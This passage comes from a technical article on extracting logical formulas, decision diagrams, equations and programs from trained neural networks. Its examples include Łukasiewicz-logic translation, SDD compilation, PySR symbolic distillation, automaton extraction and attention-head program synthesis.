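The formula for the whole neuron is therefore **x1 ⊙ (x3 ⊙ ¬x2)**. On zeros and ones, it means "x1 and x3 and not x2". The formula also matches the neuron for inputs between 0 and 1. For example, both give 0.6 for inputs 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8.

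**Step 3: substitute layer by layer.** The formula for a neuron in a later layer has the previous layer's neurons as its variables. The algorithm replaces each variable with that neuron's formula, and repeats this until the only variables left are the network's inputs.

### The exclusive-or network

The exclusive-or network has hidden neurons h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and its output is h1 − 2·h2. On inputs between 0 and 1, h1 can reach 2 and needs two slices. Since h2 never exceeds 1, it needs only one. Step 1 gives

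```
a = σ(x1 + x2)          first slice of h1
b = σ(x1 + x2 − 1)      second slice of h1
c = σ(x1 + x2 − 1)      h2
output = σ(a + b − 2c)
```

Clipping doesn't change the output, which already lies between 0 and 1. Because b and c are the same neuron, a + b − 2c equals a − b. Step 2 rewrites σ(a − b) as a ⊙ ¬b, a as x1 ⊕ x2, and b as x1 ⊙ x2. Substitution gives **(x1 ⊕ x2) ⊙ ¬(x1 ⊙ x2)**, which has four literals.

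Zhang and Bölcskei make the same simplification without comment in their one-variable example, but it matters a lot for the result. If we overlook it and treat a, b and c as unrelated, step 2 turns the output neuron into

```
¬((((¬(a ⊕ b) ⊕ c) ⊙ ¬(a ⊙ b)) ⊕ c) ⊙ (¬(a ⊙ b) ⊕ c))
```

This formula uses a, b and c nine times in total. Each stands for a formula with two literals, so the final formula has 18 literals. It is as exact as the short one, but few readers would recognise it as exclusive-or.

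Chang's completeness theorem, which Zhang and Bölcskei use in their later work, implies that the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic can transform any formula into any other that computes the same function. But the theorem doesn't specify the steps or establish whether a shorter formula exists.

### Fractional and real weights

Unless someone trains the weights to be integers, Zhang and Bölcskei have to add operations to the logic.

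Rational Łukasiewicz logic has a division operation δ for every positive integer, with δ₂x = x/2, δ₃x = x/3 and so on. To convert a clipped neuron with rational weights, the algorithm finds the least common multiple s of all the denominators. It multiplies the weighted sum f by s, which makes every coefficient an integer, and cuts the result into s slices:

```
σ(f) = (1/s)·σ(sf) + (1/s)·σ(sf − 1) + … + (1/s)·σ(sf − (s − 1))
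```

Each slice is a neuron with integer weights, so step 2 works on it as before. For example, the average of two inputs is σ(½x1 + ½x2). Here s = 2, and the slices are σ(x1 + x2) and σ(x1 + x2 − 1), which are x1 ⊕ x2 and x1 ⊙ x2. The formula is δ₂(x1 ⊕ x2) ⊕ δ₂(x1 ⊙ x2), or half the "or" of the two inputs plus half their "and".

Real training rarely produces a weight as simple as ½. Suppose it gives h2 a weight of −1.98 instead of −2. The output neuron becomes σ(a − 0.98b), the common denominator is 50, and the algorithm needs 50 slices with coefficients 50 and −49. Computers store weights as binary fractions, so every stored network has rational weights. But a 32-bit weight between ½ and 1 can have a denominator of 2²⁴, which would require nearly 17 million slices for one neuron.

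The version for real weights avoids the slices. It adds an operation Δ that multiplies a truth value by any fixed number r between 0 and 1, so that Δᵣx = r·x. Step 2 can then remove any fraction of a variable at once. If f° = f − m·x1 for some m between 0 and 1, then σ(f) = (σ(f°) ⊕ m·x1) ⊙ σ(f° + 1). The network with the weight −1.98 now has the formula

```
(x1 ⊕ x2) ⊙ ¬Δ₀.₉₈(x1 ⊙ x2)
```

This formula again has four literals, and it correctly gives 0.02 on the input (1, 1). It is short because it uses the network's number, 0.98, directly. Here that number is easy to interpret as "almost fully", but a formula with thousands of such multipliers would be about as hard to interpret as the weights.

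Even with integer weights, slicing neurons and substituting formulas can produce an exponentially long formula. In *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) define a network's "logical twin" as a set of formulas that computes exactly what the network computes, and they construct one whose size grows only polynomially. They see formal verification as a more immediate use for such twins than human reading.

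### Inputs beyond 0 and 1

So far, the inputs and outputs have had to lie between 0 and 1. Heiman and colleagues remove this restriction by rescaling, but their rescaling maps 0 to the truth value ½, which plain Łukasiewicz logic cannot express. As a result, that logic cannot add two rescaled inputs. If it had a formula for x + y, we could replace y with "not x", which stands for −x under this mapping, and get a formula for x − x = 0. That formula would express the constant ½, which McNaughton's theorem rules out.

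Heiman and colleagues therefore use Rational Pavelka logic, which adds a constant for every rational truth value. With the constant ½, the logic can express a ReLU by subtracting ½, cutting off the result at 0, and adding ½ back. If the logic can also multiply by constants, it matches ReLU networks with rational weights on any bounded range of inputs.

They state that the multiplication is unnecessary, but this isn't quite true under their definition, which uses the same k for inputs and output. Without multiplication, formulas still have only integer slopes, so none can represent ReLU(x/2). The construction works if the input and output scales may differ. It multiplies the network by a common denominator D, so the inputs need a range D times as wide as the output's. For x/2, the formula is the variable x, with the output read on a scale half as wide as the input's.

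Exact extraction doesn't have to use logical connectives at all. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) converts a ReLU network into a decision structure that asks, for each neuron in turn, whether its weighted sum is at least 0. For the exclusive-or network, after removing a branch that no input can reach, this gives

```
if x1 + x2 < 0:      output 0
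else if x1 + x2 < 1: output x1 + x2
else:                output 2 − x1 − x2
```

These three lines are correct for all real inputs, including (−1, 0), where the equation 1 − |1 − x1 − x2| fails. They work equally well with real weights. But each test compares a weighted sum with a number, so a single line can contain 100 weights in a network with 100 inputs. Each neuron can also double the number of branches.

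### Networks that compute only zeros and ones

If a network's inputs are zeros and ones, and each neuron outputs 1 when its weighted sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, the network computes a Boolean function, whatever its weights are. A logical formula can therefore express it exactly. A truth table could too, but for a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels it would have 2²⁵⁶ rows.

*Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (Choi, Shi and colleagues, 2019) converts such networks into decision diagrams. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020), by the same four researchers, makes the method more efficient. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a flow chart in which each node tests one variable and has one exit for 0 and one for 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at an answer. Different paths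 can lead into the same node, unlike in a tree, so the diagram stores a repeated part only once.

Shi and colleagues use the example of a neuron that turns on when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C is at least 0.52. If C is off, either A or B is enough. If C is on, the neuron needs both. Testing C first, then A, then B gives a diagram with four nodes:

| Node | Tests | If 0 | If 1 | Share of inputs that end at 1 |
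|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | go to node 2 | go to node 3 | ½ |
| 2 | A | go to node 4 | answer 1 | ¾ |
| 3 | A | answer 0 | go to node 4 | ¼ |
| 4 | B | answer 0 | answer 1 | ½ |

Sharing can save a lot of space. For the exclusive-or of ten inputs, the DNF has 5,120 literals, while an OBDD needs only 19 nodes, because the only information it carries from one input to the next is whether the number of active inputs so far is odd or even.

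The last column of the table shows how to use a diagram to answer questions about all inputs at once. Working up from the bottom, we average the shares at each node's two exits to get that node's share. The top node's share is ½, so the neuron turns on for four of its eight possible inputs. The same calculation works for 256 pixels, and its running time depends on the number of nodes rather than the number of possible images, 2²⁵⁶. A similar pass finds the smallest number of pixel flips that would change the answer for a given image. Other quick checks show whether the network ignores a pixel, or whether turning it on can only push the answer one way. For a general Boolean formula, all of these questions are computationally hard.

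### Building the diagram

The program first builds a diagram for each neuron. If the weights are integers, it goes through the inputs in order and keeps a running sum. Two partial inputs with the same running sum can share a node, because the remaining inputs affect them in the same way. The number of nodes is then at most roughly the number of inputs times W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold.

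With real weights, nearly every partial input can have a different running sum, so in the worst case the diagram grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues avoid this by keeping only a few digits. In the example, multiplying by 10 and dropping the remaining decimals gives 11·A + 9·B − 10·C ≥ 5, which happens to represent the same Boolean function. Rounding can change the function, however, and the diagram is then exact only for the rounded neuron.

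To test the effect of rounding, they trained single neurons with 256 inputs to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The neurons were about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. The 2019 method, which didn't round, could only handle neurons with dozens of inputs.

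The program then combines the neurons' diagrams, working from the inputs towards the output. It uses sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), a more general type of diagram whose nodes can branch on a whole formula instead of one variable. Some functions have exponentially smaller SDDs than OBDDs. But combining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so a long series of combinations can still take too long to compute.

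### What the digit networks showed

Shi and colleagues compiled complete networks that each told two digits apart in 16 × 16 images, and for these they did not round the weights. The networks were small, with 59 neurons (calculated from the reported dimensions) and at most nine inputs per neuron. One that distinguished zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy became an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

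A diagram of that size is too large for anyone to read, but it gave precise information about the network. For one image of a zero, the shortest sufficient reason was three white pixels. As long as those three stay white, the network classifies the image as a zero, whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues filled in the rest to look like a one, and the network still classified the image as a zero. Testing on ordinary images would probably not have revealed this, since the network classifies nearly all of them correctly.

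They also compared two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points to tell ones from twos:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips needed to change the answer, over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| The same, over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The accuracies are close, but Network 1 is much harder to fool. The average over all possible images exaggerates the difference, because nearly all of those images are random noise that no user would submit. On real digits, both networks change their answer after only a few well-chosen pixels are flipped.

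### From diagrams back to solvers

A diagram takes a long time to build but answers questions quickly, so it is most useful when there are many questions or when a question involves counting. Bertossi and León, in *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, use a related type of circuit to compute Shap scores, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. They found this much faster than computing the scores by querying the network. For a single yes-or-no question, such as whether any image within three flips changes the answer, a satisfiability solver can work without a diagram. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that solvers scale better.

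*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) applies compilation to classifiers based on explicit probabilities, but recent work on larger binary networks has used solvers instead. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Each neuron is exactly an M-of-N rule, because it turns on when at least a certain number of its inputs, some of them negated, are on.

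These rules can be translated for a solver into clauses, short "or" formulas that must all hold, but a few hundred neurons can produce millions of clauses. An earlier solver, MiniSatCS by Jia and Rinard, avoided this by keeping each neuron as a single constraint. But the standard proof format doesn't support such constraints, so a separate program could not check MiniSatCS's results. Yang and colleagues built a solver that also keeps each neuron as a single constraint, and they extended the proof format to support these constraints. They also adapted a counting program that estimates, within a chosen margin of error, how many altered inputs change the network's answer.

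Both programs produce proofs that a separate program can check. On a set of robustness benchmarks, they gave fully checked answers to 99% of the yes-or-no questions and 86% of the counting questions, compared with 62% and 4% for the best earlier methods. During development, the checking also exposed a bug in how the new solver handled neuron constraints.

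## Fitting equations to parts of a network

Exact extraction translates every neuron, so its formulas tend to grow with the network. Symbolic distillation ignores the neurons inside a component and works only from the component's inputs and outputs. It searches for a short equation that gives nearly the same outputs. The equation is usually only approximate, but the user can decide how long it may be. The procedure has six steps:

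1. Choose a component of the trained network, such as a layer or a small network inside a larger one.
2. Run the whole network on sample data and record what enters and leaves the component.
3. Search for equations that reproduce the outputs from the inputs. A component with eight outputs needs eight equations.
4. Read the list of the best equations at each size. This list is the Pareto front, and no equation on it has a rival that is both shorter and more accurate.
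5. Choose one equation from the list.
6. Put it in the network in place of the component, and retrain the rest of the network to compensate for the errors it introduces.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, present software that does this for components written in PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks.

### How PySR searches

SymTorch uses PySR for the third step. PySR is an open-source program for symbolic regression, described by Cranmer in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023). It represents each equation as an expression tree and improves the equations by an evolutionary method. By default it keeps 40 separate populations of 1,000 equations each, which start as random expressions with three nodes, such as x1 + 3.2.

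In each round, PySR draws a few equations from a population and usually picks the fittest. It copies that equation and makes a random change, such as replacing an operator, adding or deleting a node, or swapping a branch with another equation. The new equation replaces the oldest one in the population rather than the worst, which helps keep the search from settling too early on one kind of equation.

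After many such rounds, PySR simplifies the equations and adjusts their constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It simplifies only occasionally because a useless expression can be one change away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals 0, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y. PySR also occasionally moves good equations between populations.

PySR measures complexity by the number of nodes in the tree, unless the user gives some operators a higher cost. The traditional way to favour short equations is to add a fixed penalty for each node. PySR instead penalises whichever sizes have recently been common in the population:

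```
penalised error = prediction error × exp(recent frequency of this size)
```

This keeps the search active at every size, so the Pareto front includes both rough short equations and accurate long ones. To choose among them, PySR gives each equation a score that compares it with the next shorter one on the list:

```
score_j = − log(loss_j / loss_(j−1)) / (complexity_j − complexity_(j−1))
```

The loss is the equation's prediction error. The highest score goes to the equation with the largest proportional drop in error per added node.

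### Dividing a law into parts

The number of possible equations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a direct search is infeasible on data with hundreds of variables. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network to divide the problem into smaller ones, and later work on symbolic distillation builds on it.

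They give the example of a quantity z that depends on 100 time steps with five measurements each. The true law is z = (y1 + … + y100)², where each y is exp(x3) + cos(2·x1) for the measurements at that step. This law has the form a(sum of b), where a is the square and b is the expression at each step. Suppose there are a billion candidates for a and a billion for b. Searching for the whole law means considering every pair, or 10¹⁸ candidates, while searching for a and b separately means considering only two billion. In general, if each part has N candidates, searching for the parts separately reduces the total from N² to 2N.

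Searching for b separately requires b's output at each step, which nobody has measured but the network supplies. If one part of the network computes b, another part computes a, and a plain sum connects them, training on z alone produces values for both. Someone still has to guess the form a(sum of b) before training.

For interacting particles, that guess comes from Newtonian physics. Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which treats each particle as a node and each pair of particles as an edge. A small network, the edge model, takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second small network, the node model, turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. The training data include the accelerations but not the forces between pairs.

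The messages should nevertheless correspond to forces if the network is right in every situation. With one neighbour, the node model converts one message into the effect of one force. With two neighbours, it receives the sum of two messages and must produce the sum of the two effects, so it must be linear in the message. If the message has as many components as the force, we can invert the node model, so each message is a linear transformation of the true force. The transformation can rotate, stretch or mix the force's components, and it can depend on the properties of the receiving particle.

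The condition on the number of components matters a lot in practice. Cranmer and colleagues tested how well the true forces explained the main message components in eight simulations, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for none. With 100 components per message, R² was at most 0.036. With two or three, to match the dimensions of the simulated space, it was at least 0.947. Keeping 100 components but penalising their absolute size during training, known as L1 regularisation, gave at least 0.977 in six simulations but almost 0 in the two with electric charges.

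Cranmer and colleagues then fitted equations to the messages with Eureqa, a program older than PySR, and recovered known force laws. They also applied the method to a dark matter simulation, where nobody knew the correct formula, and found a new one that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures. This formula worked better than the graph network on data unlike the training data.

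### Reading a force law off the Pareto front

Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiments with PySR on four force laws in two dimensions. They added pruned networks, which start with 100 numbers per message and gradually remove the ones that vary least until two remain. Each law gives two messages to explain, eight in total. PySR found the right form for all eight in the pruned networks and in those that had two-number messages from the start. It found six in the networks trained with the L1 penalty and four in the unrestricted networks. Some of the formulas counted as correct have flaws, such as a missing term or an extra constant in a denominator.

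Prediction error did not show which networks were readable. On the charged particles, the unrestricted network was slightly more accurate than the pruned one (an error of 18.2 against 19.4), but PySR recovered neither of the unrestricted network's messages. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and SymbolNet go further than pruning by shaping the whole network for extraction during training.

The next table shows part of the Pareto front for one message in a pruned network. The force in this simulation is inversely proportional to the square of the distance r, so its horizontal and vertical components are proportional to Δx/r³ and Δy/r³. The mass of the other particle is m2, and c is a constant that differs from row to row. The scores are calculated from the published losses.

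| Complexity | Equation | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0888 | – |
| 10 | c/(r·(r + Δx)) + 0.08 | 0.0843 | 0.04 |
| 12 | c·Δx/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | c·m2·Δx/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | c·m2·(Δx + Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | c·m2·(Δx + 0.59·Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | c·(m2 + 0.06)·(Δx + 0.59·Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

(Tan and colleagues print the equation of complexity 18 without c, but the complexity implies that a constant belongs there.)

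PySR selects the equation of complexity 18, which is a good choice. The equation mixes the two force components, as the linearity argument allows. It omits the receiving particle's own mass, m1, because the edge model has learned accelerations instead of forces, and the node model can produce correct predictions from either. But the equation of complexity 16 scores almost as high, despite having twice the error.

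Tan and colleagues also made the search easier by giving it Δx, Δy and r instead of the raw positions, and by adding to r the same small constant that the simulator uses. This is reasonable for testing the method, but a scientist who doesn't know the law wouldn't always know which variables to supply.

The scoring rule can also choose an equation that is too long. Because it uses the ratio of two losses, halving a tiny error counts as much as halving a large one. Tan and colleagues asked the small language model Llama-3.2-1B to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert temperatures, and count the ones in a string of six digits, then fitted equations to its answers. The correct equation was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but PySR preferred a longer one each time. For multiplication it chose

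```
x1 · (x0 + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x0)))
```

The added fraction is usually far smaller than x0. Tan and colleagues interpret such terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. They may be right, but there is no obvious reason why a language model would take the sine of a three-digit number, and the term could just as well be PySR's best fit to scattered mistakes.

### Solutions to differential equations

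Tan and colleagues next trained physics-informed networks on only ten data points from each of three physical systems. The training penalises departures from a given differential equation as well as errors on the data. The trained networks can produce any number of further points for the search, and they used 5,000 per system. The search took about five minutes on a high-end Apple computer.

| System | True solution | Distilled equation |
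|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(3.142x)·e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t) |
| Travelling wave | sin(3.142x)·cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005·e^(−2t)·cos(19.900t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t)·cos(19.625t) |

Each distilled equation has nine nodes but a complexity of 13, because Tan and colleagues count each sine, cosine or exponential as 3. The heat equation gives a diffusivity of 0.201, which is closer to the true 0.200 than the network's own parameter, 0.196. The oscillator equation is less accurate. It lacks the offset of 0.100, and its lower frequency only partly compensates.

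These networks were given the governing differential equation, and the oscillator network was also given the equation's constants. So the experiment shows that distillation can turn a network's numerical solution into a readable formula, which is an easier test than discovering an unknown law.

### When the coordinates are arbitrary

The Lorenz system is three equations that describe a chaotic motion. Tan and colleagues simulated it, used a random linear map to turn its three variables into ten, and trained a network on the ten. The network compresses them to three numbers, uses a small inner network of 4,611 parameters to compute how those three change, and expands the result back to ten. They then used PySR to replace the inner network with three equations.

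The distilled equations look nothing like Lorenz's, partly because the network can use any three linear mixtures of the original coordinates. Lorenz's equations contain products of at most two variables, and a linear change of coordinates can't raise that number. Two of the three distilled equations contain products of three variables, so those terms must come from imperfections in the network or the search.

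The equations still produce the two lobes when mapped back to the original coordinates. On the trajectory used for training, their mean squared error is 15.5, compared with 8.2 for the network. Retraining the compression step around the fixed equations reduces their error to 12.5. But on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, both versions with equations are much more accurate than the original network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the inner network had overfitted to a single trajectory. The equations were too short to reproduce all of its errors, so they predicted the new trajectories better even though they matched the network imperfectly.

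A classifier's output is even less constrained. Suppose a network decides whether a point lies inside a circle, which depends only on g = x² + y². The network's output could be any decreasing function of g, probably a steep curve from 1 to 0 with no simple equation. Wetzel (2024) points out in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* that it is therefore impossible in general to write a classifier as an equation, even when its decision depends on a quantity that has one.

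Wetzel's solution is to treat all functions that encode the same concept as equivalent and look for a readable equation among them, rather than try to match the output. In the example, g, g³ and the network's steep curve all count as the same answer.

Gradients make such a comparison possible. A gradient points in the direction in which a function increases fastest, and by the chain rule, the gradient of any function of g is a multiple of the gradient of g. At the point (1, 2), for example, g has gradient (2, 4) and g³ has gradient (150, 300), which points the same way. A search can therefore test a candidate by comparing directions, without finding the steep curve. Applied to a single hidden neuron, the same approach finds the quantity the neuron depends on, but not exactly how its output varies with that quantity.

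### Equations for one neighbourhood

Some networks are too complicated for any short equation to describe overall, but a short equation may still describe them near a single input. The standard method for this, LIME, perturbs the input, records the network's outputs and fits a linear model to them. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, instead fits an equation by symbolic regression and adds real data points from nearby.

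Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on five inputs from each of eight datasets. SLIME was usually much closer to the network. Near one input in a breast cancer dataset, its equation agreed with the network's decision on all nearby points, while LIME's linear model agreed on 9% of them. LIME was better at a few inputs, including one in the Adult dataset, where it matched the network's probabilities almost perfectly and SLIME didn't.

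The size of the gap may be misleading, though. On California house prices, LIME's R² was between −74 and −7. A linear model can score about 0 by predicting a constant, so values this low suggest that LIME's default settings fitted its model to a different neighbourhood from the one used for scoring. SLIME's R² was also negative at three of the five inputs, so the local average would have been a better prediction than its equation there.

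The equations aren't always easy to read either. One from the Adult dataset explains a single prediction like this:

```
1/(x24 + (x33 + x25)·(x38 + 32.90·(x48 + x47 − 1.03·(x24 + x49)·(x11 + x61))) + 1.06)
```

It uses only nine of the 108 inputs, but few people could tell from it what would change the prediction.

### Replacing layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues also used equations to make a language model faster. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 feed-forward layers, each of which takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many variables for PySR. They therefore reduced the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. PySR then had to find eight equations in 32 variables for each layer.

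The researchers replaced the layers in order, starting with those whose replacement raised perplexity the least. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, and it was 10.79 before any changes. In one comparison, they compressed the data in the same way but kept the original layer, and in another they removed the layer altogether.

| Layers changed | Rise with equations | Rise with compression only | Rise with layers removed | Speed gained by equations |
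|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |

When equations replace up to three layers, they usually do about as much damage as compression alone. Most of the loss in quality therefore comes from reducing 1,536 numbers to 32 and 8, so better equations would hardly help. The model's second layer is an exception, because compression alone raised perplexity by about 5 but the equations raised it by nearly 2,000. Beyond three layers, the equations do better than the original layers on compressed data, perhaps because PySR fitted them to that data, while the original layers were not retrained for it.

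Replacing a layer with equations is only modestly better than removing it. Removing the least important layer raises perplexity by 0.57, and using equations instead avoids only about a fifth of that increase. Tan and colleagues state that the versions with one to seven replaced layers all lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among open models of similar size, but their measurements support this only for the versions with one to four. With five layers replaced, Qwen has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B but is slower, processing 5,302 tokens a second compared with Llama's 6,048. With six or seven, it is slower than Llama and has higher perplexity.

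Nor do these equations explain the layers, because each of their 32 variables is a mixture of 1,536 activations with no known meaning.

### When there is no law to find

Distillation can also show that a network predicts well without having learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they applied symbolic regression to its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. Tan and colleagues add that the law varied from sample to sample.

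The variation between samples is more convincing evidence than the strangeness of any one equation, which could just mean that the search had failed. If the transformer had used one law throughout, the search should have found roughly the same equation in every sample. The results suggest that the transformer uses a collection of shortcuts that each work for some orbits.

Failing to find a law in one component doesn't prove that the network as a whole lacks it. In the unrestricted graph networks, the search often missed the law even though the predictions were accurate, because the messages could spread the force over 100 numbers.

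### Finding a law and finding its mechanism

Most recent work on symbolic regression fits equations directly to data rather than to a trained network. Language models now often guide the search for equations. For example, *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) optimises a team of language-model agents that choose PySR's variables, operators and starting guesses.

SRHarness, a similarly named but separate system from Tsinghua University, gives such agents shared tools and a lasting record of the equations they have tried. According to 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese press account of the work, SRHarness recovered 93.69% of the equations in a standard benchmark, compared with 62.16% for the best earlier method. Its score fell to 72.97% when the researchers removed the scientific background and the meanings of the variables, so part of its success came from what the language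 model already knew about science.

The same laboratory built MechBench to test whether an agent that finds a law also finds the mechanism behind it. Kepler's laws, for instance, describe how planets move, while Newton's theory also gives their acceleration towards the sun. MechBench has 512 problems based on altered versions of real scientific mechanisms, so that agents can't answer from memory. An agent has to state both the law and the mechanism, and the benchmark checks whether the mechanism correctly predicts internal quantities that the law doesn't specify.

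On a core set of 80 problems, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6-sol found the law in 35% of cases and the mechanism in 13.75%. With the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures rose to 72.5% and 47.5%. When GPT-6 Astra got the law right, it still missed at least part of the mechanism 43% of the time.

An equation fitted to a whole network's predictions can describe the observations correctly but give no information about the internal quantities that produce them. The same problem arises in MechBench, although it doesn't involve distillation. The graph networks avoided this problem because a separate part of their structure represented the force between each pair of particles, so the search could fit an equation to that part alone.

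## Extracting programs from sequence and language models

The networks in the earlier sections take a fixed number of inputs. Text can have any length, so a formula for a network that processes text must repeat steps, as a program does. The first extraction methods for sequences were for recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

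### Recurrent networks as finite automata

A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has only a limited number of states. After each symbol it moves to a new state or stays where it is, and its final state determines whether it accepts or rejects the sequence. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns the smallest automaton for a pattern from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given sequence fits the pattern. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample.

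Suppose a network accepts a sequence when the number of 1s in it is a multiple of three. Membership queries show that it accepts the empty sequence and "0", and rejects "1", "10" and "11". An automaton with two states fits these answers. It starts in an accepting state, moves to a rejecting state at the first 1, and stays there. The equivalence query then returns the counterexample "111", which the network accepts. So "1" and "11" must lead to different states, because adding a 1 to "11" gives an accepted sequence, while adding a 1 to "1" gives a rejected one. The next proposed automaton has three states and is correct.

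Running the network answers a membership query. An equivalence query is harder, because there are infinitely many sequences to check. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, divided the space of hidden states into regions and treated each region as a single state. This gives a second, rougher automaton to compare with the one produced by L*. When the two automata classify a sequence differently, the method runs the network on it. If the network's answer differs from that of the L* automaton, the sequence is a counterexample for L*. If not, some region contains hidden states that behave differently, and the method splits it. The process stops when the two automata agree or time runs out, so the final automaton is well tested but hasn't been proved equivalent to the network.

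The counterexamples found during extraction can be more useful than the automaton itself. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on its training and test data, but the extraction soon found strings that the network misclassified, such as "25.net".

The automaton stays small only if the network has learned a pattern that needs few states. Recognizing balanced brackets requires counting the open brackets, and no finite automaton can count without limit. An automaton that is correct up to a nesting depth of k needs k + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to k and one for sequences that have already failed. Weiss and colleagues extracted a series of growing automata from a network trained on this task, and the later automata handled deeper nesting.

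Mistakes in the network also add states. An automaton needs only two states to accept every sequence with an odd number of 1s. If the network follows that rule for up to twenty 1s but accepts every sequence with more, an automaton that matches it exactly has to count the 1s, which takes 22 states. Some simple patterns need many states even without mistakes. "The tenth symbol from the end is 1" needs 1,024, because the automaton has to remember the last ten symbols, while a program can keep them in a list and look up the tenth from the end.

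### From states to Python

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned recurrent networks into programs. Their method, MIPS, starts with a very small network trained on an algorithmic task, such as adding two binary numbers digit by digit. The network's hidden states often form tight clusters on a regular grid. MIPS labels the grid points with integers or bits and records in a table how each input moves the network between them. It then searches for a short logical or arithmetic expression that reproduces the table, and writes the result as Python code.

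For binary addition, the state has to store the carry. The table has eight rows, one for each combination of the carry and the two digits, and two lines of code can replace it:

```
digit = (a + b + carry) % 2
carry = (a + b + carry) // 2
```

The first line takes the remainder after division by 2, and the second takes the whole-number part of the quotient. The new carry is 1 when at least 2 of a, b and the old carry are 1, which is an M-of-N rule.

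MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, given examples of the tasks, solved 30 but missed 13 of those that MIPS solved, though this comparison is now mainly of historical interest. MIPS can fail because the hidden states do not fall on a grid, which leaves no table to simplify, or because the table has no expression short enough for the search to find.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extended automaton extraction in 2019 to networks that predict the probability of the next symbol. Michaud and colleagues left transformers to later work. A transformer has no fixed-size hidden state to turn into a table, because it keeps activations for every token it has read. Recent methods therefore extract programs from single components of a transformer.

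### Attention heads as programs

One such component is the attention head, which moves information between tokens. In models that process text from left to right, a head gives each token a set of weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information comes from each position. The weights for a whole text form a square table, the attention matrix, with one row per token.

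Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write a Python function for each head's matrix. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the transformer on simple children's stories and record the attention matrices.
2. Select the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them in a prompt, along with the words they connect.
3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a function that takes a sentence and returns a complete attention matrix.
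4. Show it the examples on which the function did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
5. Keep whichever version does better on stories that were not in the prompt.

Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150 and produced one program per head. The programs can use standard language-processing libraries such as spaCy, whose parser is itself a neural network, so a short program may not be fully explicit.

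The score is a form of the intersection over union that Mu and Andreas used for image regions. It takes the smaller and the larger of the real and predicted weights at each position in the matrix, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of a token's attention to the first token in the text and 0.1 to the token itself. A program that gives all the attention to the first token scores 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, on that row.

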